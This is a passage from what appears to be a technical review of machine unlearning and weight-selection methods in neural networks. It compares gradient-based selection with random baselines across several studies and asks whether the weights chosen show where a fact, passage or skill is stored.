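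Storage and ease of editing can differ, as in a sum of two weights, f = u + v, with u = 6 and v = 0. The output comes entirely from u. The removal score w g, which estimates how much of the current output comes from a weight, is 6 for u and 0 for v. But the derivative g, which measures how easily editing a weight changes the output, is 1 for both, so subtracting 6 from v cancels the output just as well as removing u.

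Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that editing a fact in one layer may override what other layers contribute, since each layer adds information to a running sum. They interpret their result as showing that tracing and editing are ways to answer different questions, which seems right.

The result undermines inferences from a fact's location to the best place to edit it, and from a successful edit to the fact's location, but it doesn't refute localisation. Hase and colleagues got the same result with a second method of locating facts, which sets activations to zero. Both methods work on activations, so the result doesn't directly test scores computed from weight gradients.

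*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) formalises the distinction by defining the value of a set of weights as the final result of running a fixed unlearning procedure that may update only that set. The best set is the one with the highest value among all sets of an allowed size. Finding it would take a full training run for each candidate, so practical methods need a shortcut, and choosing weights by where information is stored may be a poor one.

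### Training only the selected weights

Unlearning methods often use gradients to choose which weights to update. *SalUn* (2023) updates only the weights with large gradients for the data to be forgotten, in models that classify or generate images. It adds this selection to four existing unlearning methods and compares each with its original version. The selection worked best with a method that retrains the model on random labels. The comparison shows that restricting the updates can help, but testing whether the choice of weights matters requires a comparison with a random selection of the same size.

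*GRAIL* (2025) adds a contrast set for language models. In each layer, it ranks weights by their mean absolute gradient on the text to forget and, separately, on the text to keep. It then freezes weights that rank highly for both. Because it selects the same share of weights in every layer, the selection can't be used to tell whether some layers matter more than others.

*Sharpness-Aware Parameter Selection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) instead updates the weights with the smallest second derivatives of the training loss. Optimal Brain Damage would give most of these weights low scores. The argument for choosing them is that they are the hardest to shift during unlearning. If so, a weight's importance is again different from the benefit of updating it.

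Choosing weights at random is a standard baseline in ordinary fine-tuning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Performance with Gradient-Based Parameter Selection*, update only the weights with the largest absolute gradients at each training step. The table compares this method's average scores on coding or maths benchmarks with those from training all the weights and from training the same share of weights, chosen at random.

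| Model and task | All weights | Random weights | Largest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, coding | 58.8 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 51.2 | 49.9 | 53.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, coding | 72.0 | 71.5 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, maths | 53.7 | 55.8 | 57.0 |

Gradient selection had the best average each time, but its lead over random selection was only 1.0 to 3.7 points. Random selection scored higher on some individual coding tests, and on Llama-3-8B it achieved almost two-thirds of gradient selection's improvement over full training. Much of the benefit there seems to come from updating fewer weights at a time. Gradient selection also selects weights again at every step, so it doesn't identify a fixed set that holds the skill.

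In Stoehr and colleagues' unlearning test, randomly selected weights did far worse than high-gradient weights. The test used a fixed selection of only 0.1% of the weights and ran for ten steps. These conditions favour high-gradient weights, which by definition change the loss fastest for steps of equal size. Their success confirms that the gradient predicts the effect of small changes, but it is weak evidence that these weights store the passage. The smaller damage to other passages is better evidence, because high gradients on the memorised text do not guarantee it.

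A further problem is that training can change which components are behind a skill. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) finds that these components change drastically for skills that rely mainly on attention, so a map made before training becomes inaccurate. In its test of unlearning hazardous biology, random selection scored 0.716 and 0.441 on two of the measures, while selection based on the model's mechanisms scored 0.736 and 0.457.

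### Which targets gave small, specific sets

The sizes of the selected sets are hard to compare, because the researchers usually chose them.

| Target | Model | Selected | What determined the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | BERT-base | About 4 of 36,864 neurons | Threshold adjusted to give 2 to 5 |
| Memorised passages | GPT-Neo 125M | 0.1% of weights | Fixed in advance |
| One mislabelled image | ResNet-9 | 5.1 neurons on average | Number needed to change the answer |
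| One language task | RoBERTa-base | Under 0.01% of weights | Limit fixed in advance |

Only the count for mislabelled images measures how many units an answer depends on, and it may partly reflect how fragile the answers are. For the other targets, researchers chose the size of the set, so the useful evidence is how well the set works and what else it affects.

By that standard, the task grafts are the strongest case. They beat both random weights and the most-changed weights, and they mostly helped their own task and similar ones. Knowledge neurons were fairly specific to a relation, but changing them often failed to change the answer. Results were least stable for memorised passages, where different methods identified different layers and components. *LACUNA* (2026) cites evidence that such methods select largely the same neurons for different memorised sequences.

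The difference is more likely due to when the model learned the information than to how broad the target is, since a broader target did not lead to a larger or vaguer set of parameters. A fine-tuned skill has a checkpoint from just before it was learned, so comparing the model before and after fine-tuning excludes everything it already knew. Facts and passages from the original training have no such checkpoint, because the model learned them together with everything else.

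When methods disagree, it is also hard to tell which is right without knowing where the information is stored. *LACUNA* points out that judging one attribution method by the weights another selects measures only whether the two agree. It instead fixes the storage location before the model sees the information, as in the planted-sentence benchmark, and then tests whether unlearning methods find that location.
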